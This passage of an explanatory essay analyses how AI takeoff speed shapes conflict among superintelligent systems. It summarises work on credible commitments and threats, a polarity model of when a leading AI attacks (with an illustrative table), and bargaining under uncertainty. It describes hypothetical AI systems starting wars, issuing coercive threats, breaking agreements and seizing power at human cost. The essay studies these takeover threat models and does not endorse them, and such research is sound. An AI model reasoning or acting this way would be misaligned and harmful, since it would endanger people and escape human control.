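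Clifton doubts that this ability would arrive early enough. In a slow takeoff with several competing systems, AI might be able to start a destructive war well before it could design a trustworthy successor or examine how a rival works. A system that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might also fall behind. If a slow takeoff left two years between being able to fight and being able to make binding promises, a takeoff ten times as fast would shorten that gap to about ten weeks. For conflict among AI systems, a slow takeoff could therefore be more dangerous than a middle one, unless it gave people time to develop better ways of making commitments first.

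More credible commitments can cause wars as well as prevent them. Clifton warns that systems able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives the example of one AI that demands half of a resource while another demands 70 percent. If both have committed to these demands, they may fight even though each knows exactly what the other will do. A system could avoid this by making its demands depend on its rival's, but it would have to learn about the rival's commitments before fixing its own.

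A difference in speed makes this harder. A faster system might commit to demanding a large share before a slower one had worked out how to respond. The slower system might then refuse to look at the commitment, hoping to show that threats cannot influence it. The slower system might also be unable to check how the faster one has changed since they made their agreement. Mohseni's warning about outwitting enforcement would then apply between AI systems too, and the commitment problem would return.

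### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the leading system attacks as soon as it can and the next system defends itself as soon as it can. If both take the same time to complete their takeoff, the leader wins when

attack time < head start + defence time

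Takeoff time affects both sides equally and cancels out, so takeoff speed matters only if it changes the other times. Suppose an attack takes three times as long to prepare as a defence and the leader has a 60-day head start. The leader then wins if its attack takes less than 90 days to prepare. If a faster takeoff cuts the attack time from 150 days to 15 without shortening the head start, the leader goes from losing to winning easily.

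The leader's head start also depends on how long each takeoff lasts. If the second system takes ten days longer to complete its takeoff, the leader effectively gains ten days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the extra constraints needed to align a system with human interests might make it slightly less capable. If those constraints also slowed its takeoff, a misaligned system could gain an advantage.

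They then let the leader weigh its chance of success against how much it would lose by failing. Suppose the leader values a successful attack at 1, peace at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.2. It attacks if its chance of success is above 37.5 percent.

| Leader's chance of success | Does it attack? | Chance of a failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0% |
| 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 70% | Yes | 30% |
| 95% | Yes | 5% |

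A failed attack is most likely when the leader has just enough of an advantage to try. If a faster takeoff steadily improves the leader's chances, long wars between AI systems would be most likely at a middle speed, because at higher speeds the leader would usually win at once. This result is the closest parallel to the hump in risk between states, but the numbers are invented and the calculation measures only failed attacks. A quick victory could still be disastrous for people, especially if the winner did not share their goals.

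The two philosophers tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences, partly because some of them might defend human interests. They accept that people could become "civilian casualties" in a long war between the others. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several competing systems because hardware limits growth and the leading systems are likely to be close in ability. If he is right, one system is less likely to win swiftly, but more pairs of systems might fight.

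Bargaining might prevent these attacks, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a leader would keep an agreement. If the second system gave something up in exchange for peace, the leader could accept the concession and attack later, perhaps with a better chance of winning. Trade between the two systems might give the leader a reason not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn against applying their simple model to a war between people and AI, since people do not go through a takeoff, and defeating humanity would probably look more like a conventional war.

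AI systems that don't know which of them is ahead have more reason to defend themselves than to attack. They may also find it easier to agree on how to share power, since either could lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share this uncertainty. Two systems with equal chances of winning might each prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of getting everything, but once one had clearly won, it would have little reason to share. A fast takeoff could decide the winner within days, so the systems would have to agree before it began.
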